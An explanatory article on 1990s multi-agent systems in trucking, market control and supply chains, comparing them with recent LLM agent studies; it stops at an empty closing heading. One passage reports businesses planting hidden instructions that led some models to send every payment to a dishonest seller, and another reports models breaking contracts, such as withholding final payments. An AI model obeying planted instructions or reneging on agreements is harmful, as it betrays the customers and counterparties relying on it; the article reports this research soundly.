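# Multi-agent systems of the 1990s in supply chains and automated trading: how their agents coordinated and where coordination failed

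## What agents and multi-agent systems were in the 1990s

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs, called agents, that share an environment and affect one another's results. An agent pursues a goal using the information it has, without step-by-step instruction. In the 1990s researchers and companies built multi-agent systems to pass deliveries between trucking firms, run machine tools, manage stocks of parts and trade in markets. Each agent usually held only part of the relevant information, and the agents divided the work by sending one another messages, bids and prices.

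In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) acknowledged that the field had no agreed definition of "agent". They defined an agent as a computer system, situated in some environment, that is capable of flexible autonomous action to meet its design objectives. They excluded thermostats, which sense a room and act on it unaided, because a flexible agent must also take the initiative and deal with other agents.

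### From shared problems to separate interests

The field began in the 1970s as distributed artificial intelligence. Lesser and Corkill, in a history of their laboratory at the University of Massachusetts, trace their part in it to 1976, when Robert Kahn of DARPA, the American defence research agency, proposed linking cheap microprocessors by radio so that they could interpret sensor readings together. Because the radio links could carry little data, Victor Lesser designed a system, tested in simulation, whose processors exchanged only their high-level guesses about what the readings meant. Through the 1980s the laboratory developed the idea on a simulated network of sensors that pieced together a map of passing vehicles.

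In June 1980, 22 people met near Boston for the first workshop on distributed AI. Davis (1980) recorded their reasons for giving up the single central problem solver in *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI*. Some problems were already divided, such as when each sensor covered its own area. A sensor network could produce more data than any one site could process, and computing was much cheaper than communicating. Davis also thought that coordinating twenty medium-sized machines might be easier than building one machine twenty times as large.

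By the 1990s researchers had added arguments from business. Nwana, Lee and Jennings (1996), in *Co-ordination in software agent systems*, observed that the chairman of the telephone company BT could not know in detail what all 130,000 employees were doing, and they thought a global view equally impossible in any reasonably complex agent community. A planner also cannot simply read the costs of a firm it does not control. Márkus, Váncza and Kis (1996), in *A Market-Based Control in Distributed Manufacturing*, argued that a factory could hardly prepare top-down responses to every abrupt change in advance, and they proposed a market among agents instead.

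Separate ownership also changed what researchers could assume about the agents. In *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (1994), Durfee and Rosenschein explained that early work had assumed that agents were honest and helpful. Because one designer or team built all the agents for a common goal, it could program each of them to accept work and report truthfully. Once researchers borrowed from economics and game theory, which study people who may be neither honest nor helpful, they began to ask what an agent would do if it served only its owner's interest. The term "multi-agent system" at first referred only to this work on self-interested agents, but within a few years it also covered work on cooperative ones.

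A company that owns every agent can fix a bad result by rewriting the agents, but when the agents belong to rivals, somebody has to find rules that make helpful or truthful behaviour in each owner's interest. Economists call this task mechanism design. Jennings and colleagues used the slogan "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money" to contrast agents with objects, which are ordinary software components.

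The two kinds are not always distinct. Durfee and Rosenschein mention a program for labour negotiations in which the union and company agents shared the goal of reaching a contract but disagreed about all of its terms. An observer cannot always tell the two kinds apart by their behaviour, because agents with a common goal can also flood one another with useless messages or work at cross purposes.

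### The contract net

Reid Smith, a researcher at a Canadian defence laboratory, introduced the classic procedure for sharing out tasks in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). One agent, which Smith called the manager, announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the manager awards it to the best bidder, which he called the contractor. Any agent can take either role, and often holds both at once for different tasks.

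Smith's example comes from a simulated network for tracking road traffic. Node 25 can process signals but has no sensors, so it needs readings from other nodes. It broadcasts an *announcement* with four entries: the type of task and node 25's position; the conditions for bidding (the bidder must have a sensor and be in area A); the facts a bid must contain; and a deadline.

Node 42 meets the conditions. It has been ranking announcements from several managers by distance, and just before the nearest manager's deadline it sends that manager, node 25, a *bid*. The bid gives node 42's position and lists two sensors of type S and one of type T. Node 25 compares the bids and picks a set of nodes that will cover its area with a suitable mix of sensors. Its *award* to node 42 names only the two type-S sensors. Node 42 then does the work and returns the results in a *report*, which may be final or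 cover only part of the task.

Node 42 looks for a nearby manager, while node 25 looks for coverage, and no third party has to reconcile these different tests. A contractor can also split its task and announce the pieces, which makes it a manager too. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again. These properties appealed to builders of factory software. Jennings and colleagues describe a manufacturing system, YAMS, that used the protocol to pass production orders down from company to factory to work cell.

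Smith kept the number of messages low by having only idle nodes bid and by not telling losing bidders that they had lost. The drawback is that bids are binding and a node may have several outstanding, so it can win several tasks at once and have to queue them, which spreads the load less evenly. Durfee and Rosenschein describe another timing problem, in which an important task finds no taker because the agents suited to it are busy with jobs that others could have done, even though every agent is honest and willing.

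The basic protocol also has no payment. A bidder states how well it could do the job, but the protocol gives a rival firm's agent no reason to take the job or to be truthful about how well it could do it. Later versions, including one for trucking firms that exchanged deliveries, added prices.

### Prices as a means of control

Market-based control uses prices, with or without real money, to allocate a resource inside a technical system. The idea goes back at least to 1968, when Ivan Sutherland proposed an auction for time on a shared computer in which each user's budget reflected the importance of their project.

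Wellman's 1993 paper *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* described a general version, WALRAS, which runs a separate auction for each good. Each agent sends the auction a schedule of how much it would buy or sell at each possible price, and the auction computes the price at which supply equals demand. A new price for one good may make bids for other goods out of date, so the agents revise them, and the process repeats until prices and bids stop changing. No agent needs to know that any other exists. In the standard theory, each agent also treats prices as given and ignores its own effect on them.

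Bernardo Huberman and Scott Clearwater applied market-based control to office cooling. They gave each office in a building an agent that bid for cold air, and reported better results than with conventional controllers. Ygge and Akkermans (2011), in *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (first published in 1999), tested this market in a simulation of 100 offices. They measured how unevenly the offices deviated from their target temperatures. By that measure, the market did at least ten times better than controllers that each monitored a single room.

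Ygge and Akkermans then tested which parts of the market mattered. Removing the money term changed nothing, and neither did fixing every bid at a constant price. Removing the auction altogether made the result about ten times better, though part of that gain arose because the performance measure ignored the building's average temperature. The original market had succeeded because every agent received the temperatures and targets of all the other offices before bidding. When they gave an ordinary controller the building averages, it also performed about ten times better than the market.

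Their own replacement market needed only local data, and the arithmetic shows what a price can do. Let $\varphi$ be the change in cooling that an office would make if cold air were unlimited, and $\Delta$ the change it actually buys. The agent's score is

$$-(\Delta-\varphi)^2 - p\Delta,$$

so at price $p$ its best purchase is $\Delta = \varphi - p/2$. The total supply is fixed, which means that all the changes must add up to zero, and they do so only when $p/2$ equals the average $\varphi$ across the building. Take three offices with $\varphi$ at 3, 1 and −1. The average is 1, the price settles at 2, and the offices receive changes of 2, 0 and −2. Each gets its own need minus the building's average, which is what a central controller would have computed from everybody's data. The price supplies the one figure that a single office lacks.

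The equivalence holds for similar offices whose valves are neither fully open nor fully shut. Under those conditions the market only matched a central controller that had the data, which undercuts the period's stronger claims for markets. The remaining case for markets is where nobody can collect the data, or where agents come and go. It also matters that all 100 agents belonged to one building and had no reason to misstate their needs.

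### Two shippers and a shared link

Wellman's transport example, also a simulation, shows how two owners' interests can conflict. Two shipper agents must each move ten units of cargo, in opposite directions, across a small network. Each can split its cargo between a direct route and a detour, and the two detours share one link. The cost per unit on a link rises with traffic, and the shippers divide the cost of the shared link in proportion to their use of it. The cheapest arrangement overall costs about 1136, with each shipper sending about 2.14 units by its detour.

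That arrangement does not hold if each shipper minimises its own bill. On Wellman's cost formulas, a shipper that moves another 0.43 units onto the detour saves itself about 0.9 and adds about 1.8 to the other's bill. The other shipper has the same incentive. The shifting stops at 2.5 units each and a total cost of 1137.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A Nash equilibrium can be worse for every agent than some other arrangement, as it is here.

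Wellman's agents reached a solution costing 1143, less than one per cent above the optimum of 1136, because they took prices as given and ignored their own effect on congestion. Wellman then added a carrier agent to each link. The carriers charged the marginal cost, which is the extra cost of one more unit given what the link already carried, and their profits went back to the shippers. WALRAS then reached the optimum. The loss without carriers was small, but the incentive to overuse a shared link grows as congestion costs rise more steeply.

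A small change to the rule makes the outcome much worse. Suppose each shipper is a myopic agent, meaning that it picks the best action for the present moment and ignores how others will respond. In each round, it sends all its cargo by whichever route was cheaper in the last round. When both shippers use the direct route, the part that differs from the detour costs 30 a unit, while the corresponding part of the empty detour costs 10, so both switch. The detour now costs 70 and the direct route 20, so both switch back. Total cost swings between 1200 and 2000 for as long as the programs run.

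The oscillation is emergent behaviour, a pattern of the whole system that no agent was programmed to produce. Wellman saw prices oscillate in WALRAS itself when all the agents revised their bids at the same time, and avoided this by having them revise in random order.

Both outcomes are coordination failures, meaning that each agent does what its designer built it to do but the joint result is bad. Crashed machines and programming errors are not coordination failures in this sense. Whether a result is bad depends on how it is measured. For the shippers the measure is total cost, but among competing sellers a result may suit every agent's owner and harm the customers.

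More capable agents do not always make the whole system perform better. Jennings and colleagues cite experiments in which better decision-making by some agents either improved the system or severely degraded it. In another experiment, on negotiation, when only one agent learned, it gained at the others' expense and lowered the joint result.

Most agents of the period followed rules that a programmer had written and could trace. An LLM agent's decisions are made by a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. According to Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, the main difference is the source of the behaviour: a classic agent has explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, while an LLM agent draws on knowledge from its training and is steered by prompts, stored memories and outside tools. That knowledge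 is hard to inspect. LLM agents also communicate with one another in ordinary language, which is far more flexible than the fixed entries of a contract-net message but easier to misread.

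## Trucking firms that traded deliveries by software

Smith's contract net set the order in which agents exchange announcements, bids and awards, but did not specify how an agent should calculate its bid. Sandholm (1993) supplied a method in TRACONET, a prototype in which dispatch centres of different companies paid one another to take over deliveries.

Each centre had one agent, a fleet of trucks and responsibility for the deliveries from certain factories. The centres' territories overlapped, so more than one centre could often serve the same customer. An agent first planned routes for its own deliveries, within limits on each truck's load, route length and driving time. It then tried to improve the plan by trading deliveries.

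### Bidding at marginal cost

The trading rule rests on two quantities. Let $f(T)$ be the cost of the best routes an agent can find for a set of deliveries $T$, and let $T_{\text{cur}}$ be the set it has now. Giving away the deliveries in $T$ saves the agent

$$c_{\text{rem}}(T) = f(T_{\text{cur}}) - f(T_{\text{cur}} \setminus T),$$

and taking on new deliveries $T$ costs it

$$c_{\text{add}}(T) = f(T_{\text{cur}} \cup T) - f(T_{\text{cur}}).$$

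The cost an agent adds by taking on a delivery and the cost it saves by giving one up are both marginal costs, which depend on where its trucks are already going. A trade lowers the total cost whenever the receiver's added cost is less than the giver's saving.

In the simplest version, an agent picks one of its deliveries that ends in another centre's territory and estimates what it would save by giving it away. It announces the delivery to the centres that cover the destination and sets that saving as the maximum price. A centre that could do the job for less bids its added cost. After a fixed wait, the announcing agent takes the lowest bid. In Sandholm's test, the price was halfway between the maximum and the bid, so if the giver saved 100 and the receiver's cost was 60, the price was 80 and each side gained 20.

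The delivery changes hands at once, and every delivery always has a truck. The centres can therefore stop trading at any time and still have a workable plan, which suits a business where new orders keep arriving. But the halfway price gives a bidder a reason to overstate its cost. In the example, a bid of 90 would raise the price to 95. TRACONET's agents did not exploit this, because Sandholm had programmed them to bid the cost they calculated.

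Sandholm tested the system on one week of real data from five centres around Finland, three owned by one company and two by another, with 771 deliveries and 77 vehicles. Each agent ran on its own workstation and completed 100 to 200 cycles of bidding, awarding and announcing in half an hour. The savings reached 17 per cent compared with the routes that each centre's program had first drawn up. Those first routes came from a quick approximate method, so the figure does not measure how close the centres came to the cheapest possible plan. The test used recorded orders, so it could not establish whether rival firms would let their agents make such deals.

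Fischer, Müller and Pischel, in *Cooperative Transportation Scheduling* (1995), described a similar German system called MARS. It simulated shipping companies that cooperated in scheduling orders, and it extended the contract net so that agents could split up an order as well as assign it. Each truck was also an agent. A company announced its orders to the trucks one after another to get a first plan, and the trucks then exchanged orders to improve it. On standard test problems, the results were competitive with those of conventional central planning. Sandholm had considered using one agent per truck, but expected that in a large fleet so many agents would clog the network with messages.

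### Getting stuck one delivery at a time

Suppose depot A has two deliveries, x and y, to the same distant town. Delivering either one alone costs it 9, and delivering both costs 10, because nearly all the cost is the trip. Depot B is nearer, so its costs would be 7 for either one and 8 for both.

If depot A offers only delivery x, it saves just 1, because its truck must still make the trip for y. Depot B would need at least 7 to take x, so it does not bid. The same happens with y. Moving both deliveries would cut the total cost from 10 to 8, but moving them one at a time would first raise it to 16, with A paying 9 for one delivery and B paying 7 for the other. Agents that insist on gaining from every trade will not accept that intermediate step.

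The starting position is a local optimum, meaning no single permitted trade improves it although a better arrangement exists. Coordination fails because the rules limit the size of trades, even though every agent has calculated correctly and none has lied.

The obvious remedy is to trade x and y as a bundle. A then saves 10 and B spends 8, so any price between 8 and 10 benefits both. TRACONET's more refined agents used rules of thumb to look for such bundles. One rule joined a delivery to its neighbour on the route if giving away both saved more than a set multiple of what giving away the first alone would save. In the example, giving away both saves ten times as much as giving away one alone, so the rule would easily find the pair.

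Bundling deliveries adds computation. An agent with 20 deliveries can form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and more than a million bundles in total. It cannot safely reduce this work by checking bundles of only one size. Sandholm pointed out that when no exchange of two deliveries can improve a plan, an exchange of one or three might still improve it.

Agents can get stuck at an allocation that only a different kind of deal can improve. If two full trucks each carry a parcel that belongs on the other's route, neither has room for another parcel, so the agents have to arrange a swap. Three full trucks may need to pass parcels round in a circle, which requires a single deal covering all three. Each kind of contract gets agents out of some local optima that the other kinds cannot, but some local optima remain even when agents may use every kind separately. Contracts that combine bundles, swaps and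 several parties in one deal can always reach the cheapest allocation, even if every agent refuses deals that lose it money, but this may take far too many steps to be practical.

*K-Swaps* (2009) presented a distributed algorithm that finds exchanges of several tasks among several agents at once. These exchanges significantly reduced the cost of task allocations produced by several existing methods. The agents were cooperative and sought only to lower the team's total cost, so an exchange did not have to benefit every agent involved.

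### Winning too many auctions

An agent that waits for the result of one auction before entering the next wastes time, so Smith's protocol and TRACONET both let agents have several bids open at once. But an agent may then count the same spare capacity toward every bid. Suppose a truck has room for one more load, and either of two loads on its route would cost an extra 3. Carrying both would need a second truck and cost 20, so an agent that bids 3 for each and wins both collects 6 and spends 20.

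Winning one load can instead make another cheaper to deliver, if both fit in the truck and go to the same remote village. The right bid therefore depends on which of the other open bids will succeed. With ten bids open, there are 1,024 possible outcomes, and each is a separate routing problem. A cautious agent would bid the highest cost it might face, while an opportunistic one would bid the lowest.

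TRACONET's agents calculated each bid as though none of their other open bids would win, which is fast and usually about right when there are many bidders. Before bidding, they also checked that their trucks could carry everything if every bid succeeded. This check did not prevent unprofitable commitments, and agents sometimes had to accept deliveries at a loss.

The check also made some agents fall steadily further behind, because it took longer as an agent's open bids accumulated, and more announcements arrived while it ran. Sandholm fixed this by having agents ignore announcements older than a time limit, since a bid on an old announcement would probably arrive too late. He also had managers tell losing bidders that they had lost, a message Smith had left out. These extra messages let bidders know sooner which promises they might still have to keep.

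The simplest cure for overcommitment is to allow one open bid at a time. In Sandholm's comparison run, where each agent could have only one announcement and one bid pending, every agent's costs fell without a single setback. They fell more slowly, though, when measured in cycles of negotiation. (The agents in that run had fewer messages to handle and got through more cycles in the same time, so the difference in minutes was smaller than the difference in cycles.)

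### Contracts with a price for breaking them

TRACONET's awards were binding, so an agent that won a delivery had to carry it even if it lost money, its truck broke down or a better job came along. In Smith's contract net, a manager could cancel a task that a contractor had half finished. That did no harm among agents built to cooperate, but a trucking firm would object to the wasted fuel. If the contractor could also withdraw without penalty, an award would be worth little, because the manager would have to keep its own truck available until the delivery was done.

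A contract can list events, such as a truck failure, that release the carrier from making the delivery. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) gives three reasons why this works badly for software agents. The agents' owners do not know every event that might matter. The relevant events can occur in combination, so the number of cases to list can grow very quickly. Often only one side can observe the event, which tempts a carrier with a better offer to falsely report a breakdown.

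They had proposed an alternative in 1996, in which the contract sets a penalty for each side and either party may leave at any time by paying its penalty to the other. Nobody has to verify the reason for leaving. A very high penalty makes the contract binding in practice and a penalty of zero makes it worthless, so the two familiar kinds of contract are extreme cases of this one.

An example shows why both sides might want such a contract. A carrier can do a shipper's delivery at a cost of 8, and it has room for only one job. There is a one-in-four chance that another customer will offer it 20 for the same work. If the carrier signs nothing, its expected profit is a quarter of 12, or 3, so it will accept a binding contract only at a price of 11 or more. The shipper can always get the delivery done elsewhere for 10, so no binding contract is possible.

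Now suppose they agree on a price of 9 with a penalty of 2. Three times in four, the carrier does the job and earns 1. One time in four, it takes the better offer, pays the penalty and keeps 10. Its expected profit is 3.25, compared with 3 without a contract. The shipper pays 9 three times in four, and otherwise pays 10 elsewhere but receives 2, so its expected cost is 8.75 instead of 10. In *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, Sandholm and Lesser give the general result that breakable contracts can make a deal worthwhile for both parties when no binding contract can.

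The device also helps with the two earlier failures. Depot B could take x at a temporary loss in the hope of getting y as well, and pay to withdraw if it didn't get y. A bidder could skip the slow feasibility check, bid on a rough estimate and calculate carefully only if it won. If it won too many jobs, it could pay a known sum to drop the least valuable ones.

The main drawback is that agents may keep contracts they ought to leave. Suppose the contract pays the carrier 9, its outside offer is 14, either side owes the other 2 for leaving, and the carrier thinks the shipper is equally likely to leave or stay. If the carrier leaves now, it gets 12 after the penalty. If it waits, it gets either 16 (the outside offer plus the shipper's penalty) or 9 from the contract, which averages 12.5, so it waits. The shipper may be reasoning the same way, and both can end up bound by a contract that each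 would have paid to escape.

Sandholm and Lesser showed that breakable contracts can raise both parties' expected payoffs despite this reluctance. Their proof covers a single contract between two parties who care only about average profit and know the odds of each other's outside offers. It leaves out the most worrying case for a trucking network, in which one firm's breach forces its partner to break a promise to a third. A breach can also cost the victim more than the breaker gains, even after the penalty, and someone has to enforce that penalty.

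### How language models choose among offers

TRACONET's agents waited a fixed time for bids, then compared them by arithmetic. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, examined LLM agents that choose for themselves when to stop searching and buy. In its simulated market, assistant agents looked for restaurants or building contractors on behalf of customers, and service agents answered for the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer gained only if the purchase included every item and amenity requested, and gained more if the price was lower.

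The assistants did well when the search tool returned the three best-matching businesses, and two of the models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came very close to the best possible total for customers. They did worse at choosing among offers as they arrived. Depending on the model and the market, assistants accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The order of the search results had little effect on the stronger models, so their bias was towards proposals that arrived early.

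When the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on a minimal-reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suspect that gains fell because an assistant with a long list writes to more unsuitable businesses, some of those reply first, and the assistant takes an early offer. They did not test that explanation separately.

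In such a market, a business gains more by replying faster than by offering a better or cheaper product. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may wait longer before buying. Even without better models, a market operator could require a pause before each purchase, as TRACONET did before each award, to give slower businesses time to make an offer.

Bansal and colleagues also had businesses plant false claims and hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent every payment to the dishonest business because of the planted instructions. This kind of attack isn't possible in a contract-net bid with a few fixed entries.

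### Contracts between language models

LLM agents can write the detailed exceptions that Sandholm and Lesser thought impractical, but so far they seldom do. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models negotiated a catering contract lasting eleven simulated weeks, during which ingredients could spoil or rise in price. The models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but they included clauses for what should happen if things went wrong only when prompted to. In one of the most uncertain settings, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

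Sajja and colleagues then gave the models ready-made contracts and a partner program that followed the contract as long as the other side did. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, did so most often, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. One supplier run by Claude Opus 5 stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients. A firm deciding whether to leave a breakable contract makes the same calculation, except that here the injured party received no penalty.

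The prompts told the models to maximise their own gain, so these rates do not hold under every instruction. Easier contracts did not reduce the breaches. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced the breach rate to between 3 and 13 per cent and generally lowered their earnings.

The other approach is outside enforcement. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a board game in which two copies of a model each needed tokens that the other held. When the models could only make informal promises to pay for each other's moves, they broke about a third of the promises and earned 77 per cent of the highest possible joint score. When they could also negotiate a contract that a program enforced, they earned 89 per cent.

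On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games when a program enforced their contract, 61 per cent when they had no contract, and 46 per cent when the contract was in ordinary language and another model judged what it covered. The terms were about as generous in both kinds of contract, but players with the ordinary-language version proposed half as many further trades, apparently because they believed the contract already gave them what they needed. The six models were older and mostly weaker than those in the catering study.

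Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, point out that an LLM agent often exists for only one task, so a penalty on the agent itself has no effect. They extend the contract net, which chooses who does a task, to also limit how much money, time and computation the chosen agent may use. Exceeding any limit ends the task, and an agent that delegates work cannot hand out more than its own budget, which rules out one form of overcommitment. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, go further and block any action that the agent cannot prove to be within the contract. Neither design lets an agent pay to leave a contract when a better use for the truck appears, unless the contract allows it.

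## The Toronto supply chain agents and the search for a common language

Sandholm's trucking agents traded only the duty to make a delivery, so a few message types were enough. A manufacturer has to promise dates to customers, buy parts, schedule machines and book trucks, and a change to any of these can disrupt the others. During the 1990s Mark Fox, Mihai Barbuceanu and colleagues at the University of Toronto built agents for all of these jobs. They described the design in *Agent-Oriented Supply-Chain Management* (2000) and tested it on simulated supply chains, where random events disrupted the plans.

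### Six jobs and the conversations between them

The Toronto group divided the work among its agents by function. An order acquisition agent negotiated prices and due dates with customers. A logistics agent coordinated the plants, suppliers and distribution centres, and a transportation agent assigned vehicles to the movements that the logistics agent requested. Inside the factory, a scheduling agent decided which machine would do which job and when, a resource agent managed stocks and bought materials, and a dispatching agent released work to the shop floor.

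Because these agents mostly served one company, lying was less of a concern than late information. Each agent had to receive news of any change that affected it in time to respond. Barbuceanu and Fox handled this with structured conversations, written in COOL, a language they designed. A developer defined each type of conversation as a set of states, with rules for moving between them. Each rule listed the state in which it applied, the incoming message that triggered it, any further conditions, the reply to send and the next state.

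In a conversation about an order, for example, a customer's proposal might lead to a state in which the seller could accept, refuse or make a counter-offer. An acceptance that arrived before any proposal would match no rule, and the developer could write separate rules to recover from such errors. Smith's contract net is one fixed conversation of this kind, whereas COOL let developers write as many as a business needed. An agent could also suspend one conversation while waiting for the result of another.

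Suppose a supplier warns that a shipment of circuit boards will be four days late. The resource agent gets the warning first and looks for boards elsewhere. If it finds none, it informs the scheduling agent, which tries to repair the schedule by bringing forward jobs that need no boards. The scheduling agent may have padded the schedule in advance by allowing some jobs more time than they should take, and enough padding would let the factory absorb the delay. Otherwise the logistics agent has to find out whether another plant can make the goods or the transportation agent can make up the lost days with a faster delivery. If neither works, the order acquisition agent negotiates a later date with the customer. Each step opens a new conversation while the earlier ones wait.

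Handling a disruption this way keeps small disturbances local, but padding leaves machines idle when nothing goes wrong. Trying every local repair first also delays the news to customers, who have fewer options the later they hear. Even when every message is delivered correctly, swings in orders can still grow from firm to firm (the bullwhip effect).

One laboratory built all of the Toronto agents, so its developers could make sure that every agent used a word such as "order" in the same way. A supplier's agent written elsewhere would have needed both the same conversation rules and the same definitions.

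### The parts of a message

COOL's messages were based on KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. KQML came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a programme that DARPA launched around 1990. According to Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, the programme's main conclusion was that agents need one language for writing knowledge down, another for defining its terms, and a third for exchanging it in messages. KQML was the language for messages.

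KQML's designers drew on the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who had studied how people use words to perform actions. "The box is at the depot" can be a report, a guess or a hint that somebody should collect it, so KQML states the act separately from the content. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association with 56 members in 2002, kept this separation in its own language, which had 22 standard acts.

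In one example from the standard published by FIPA (2002), agent i asks agent j to deliver a box. The table below shows the main parts of that message. FIPA's example has no entry for the shared vocabulary, so the one in the table is invented. The language does have a slot for it. *FIPA-ACL Specifications*, a set of notes on the standards, lists this slot as "ontology", meaning a formal dictionary of terms and the relations between them.

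| Part of the message | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Act | request | Shows that i wants j to do something |
| Content | deliver box017 to location (12, 19) | Describes the action |
| Content language | FIPA-SL | Fixes the grammar of the content |
| Shared vocabulary | warehouse-terms | Names the dictionary that defines "deliver" and "location" |
| Protocol | fipa-request | Names the type of conversation, which limits the possible replies |
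| Reply tag | order567 | Lets i match the answer to the request |

Agent j replies with an *agree* message that quotes the tag and adds that the order has low priority. Once the box has arrived, j could send an *inform* message with the content "box017 is at (12, 19)". A request must contain an action and an inform must contain a statement, and a program can check this without a definition of "box".

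### Same words, different meanings

The vocabulary slot only names a dictionary, which somebody still has to write and each company has to connect to its own records. Suppose a shop's agent orders 10 units of a lamp from a supplier whose database counts lamps in cases of 12. The message is grammatical and both agents recognise the product, but the supplier sends 120 lamps instead of 10. A due date can also mean either the day the goods leave or the day they arrive, and one firm's "order" may be another firm's forecast. In FIPA's example, neither message specifies how long a low-priority box may wait.

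The Toronto group also worked on this problem in its TOVE (Toronto Virtual Enterprise) project, which wrote formal definitions of concepts such as activities, resources and products for different programs to share. With a common dictionary, ten companies need only ten translations, instead of the 45 needed to translate directly between every pair. But they have to agree on the dictionary first, and then keep it up to date as their products change. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) list the effort of maintaining such dictionaries among the reasons the older approaches saw little use, and judge the classic languages often too rigid for open settings.

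The message language KQML also split into several dialects as different projects adapted it to their own needs, and by 1998 agents from different vendors still could not communicate.

### Beliefs that nobody could inspect

FIPA hoped to prevent dialects by giving every act a formal definition in terms of what agents believe and intend. Take j's agreement to deliver the box, and let $\alpha$ be the statement that j intends to deliver it once any conditions are met. Before sending *agree*, j must satisfy

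$$B_j\,\alpha \;\wedge\; \neg B_j\,(\mathit{Bif}_i\,\alpha \vee \mathit{Uif}_i\,\alpha).$$

The first part means that j believes $\alpha$, so it intends to deliver. The second means that j does not think i already has a view about $\alpha$, whether firm ($\mathit{Bif}$) or tentative ($\mathit{Uif}$). The message is meant to make i believe $\alpha$ ($B_i\,\alpha$).

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected in 1998 that nobody could test whether an agent complied with definitions of this kind. One program may keep a list labelled "beliefs" and another may not, and two programs with identical lists can still behave differently. If j agrees and the box never comes, an observer cannot tell whether j was insincere or meant to deliver and failed. Compliance would then depend on how the designer had documented the program.

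The definitions also assume that agents are sincere, which makes them a poor fit for bargaining between companies. They also rule out some ordinary remarks, such as repeating the agreed price to close a negotiation. An agent that does this breaks the second half of the condition above, because it knows that the other side already believes that this is the agreed price.

Singh wanted to define messages by their public, social meaning. A bidder at an auction house owes the price of a winning bid, whatever they privately intended. Similarly, an *agree* message could count as a promise to deliver, and anyone with a record of messages and deliveries could check whether the sender had kept it. This approach needs a record that both sides trust and someone to act on a broken promise, but companies already have invoices, delivery notes and courts.

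In a FIPA *cancel* message, agent i tells agent j that it no longer intends the delivery to happen. The message does not oblige j to stop, and j may ignore even a separate request to stop. A supplier that has already cut the metal needs to know who will pay for it, which Sandholm and Lesser's penalties were meant to settle.

Developers could use FIPA's messages without using the formal logic that defined their meaning. JADE, an open-source platform for building agents, did not explicitly take account of that meaning, according to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*. The add-on was meant to restore it. At its simplest, it blocked inconsistent messages, such as an inform message whose content was an action.

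### Few agents crossed company boundaries

Hopes for agents that worked between companies were high at the turn of the century. Nissen (2001), in *Beyond electronic disintermediation through multi-agent systems*, argued that teams of agents could replace many of the brokers and purchasing staff who stood between buyers and sellers. Nissen expected developers to write much of these people's expertise in products, suppliers and markets into the agents.

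Five years later, Munroe, Miller and colleagues (2006), in *Crossing the Agent Technology Chasm*, studied nine applications, including a military training system, a model of a cardboard box factory and a scheduler for oil shipments. They thought agents were best suited to work involving more than one organisation, but many of the systems they found were closed, so an outsider's agent could not join even where several organisations took part. In many of the projects, the developers had invented their own languages and protocols instead of using the agent standards.

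In the clearest case of agents working between companies, they handled motor insurance claims for Interpolis in the Netherlands, KBC in Belgium and R+V in Germany. When an insurer received a claim, its agent sent the other insurer's agent a request containing the car's licence plate number and green card number, which identifies a motorist's international insurance certificate. The other agent replied with a policy number or reported that the client was unknown. A further request then identified the claim and opened a file if none existed. The exchange followed FIPA's request protocol and travelled by email, the only transport that all the companies supported.

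The developer, a small Dutch firm called Acklin, kept the agents simple and gave them no ability to negotiate. Acklin could adjust which data fields the agents used, and their format, for each company. The insurers already had a common procedure for these claims, so people had settled much of the vocabulary before anyone wrote the software. Even so, Interpolis took about a year to decide to invest. Smaller insurers declined to join because they had too few claims to recover the cost.

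Nine cases are too few to measure adoption across industry, and they probably make the technology look more successful than it was, because the European project behind the study collected them to encourage companies to use agents. Almende, which sold software for routing calls and messages, found that clients worried the system would become unpredictable when it stressed the agents' autonomy. Meanwhile, web services, which let one program call another over the internet through a published interface, became the leading way to connect separately built software. Agents were also used in industrial systems with a single owner, such as a DaimlerChrysler production line run by auctions.

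Botti, defending the earlier research, argues that by 2010 researchers had partly solved the problems of communication, cooperation and governance among agents. He says they had also developed methods for negotiation, trust and reputation that builders of LLM agents now risk reinventing. Today's protocols again use structured messages, tasks that pass through fixed stages, and directories in which agents advertise what they can do, but they have not revived the logic of beliefs. The resemblance supports Botti's claim that the problems are old, but it does not show that the old solutions would have worked between companies.

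### Current protocols for language models

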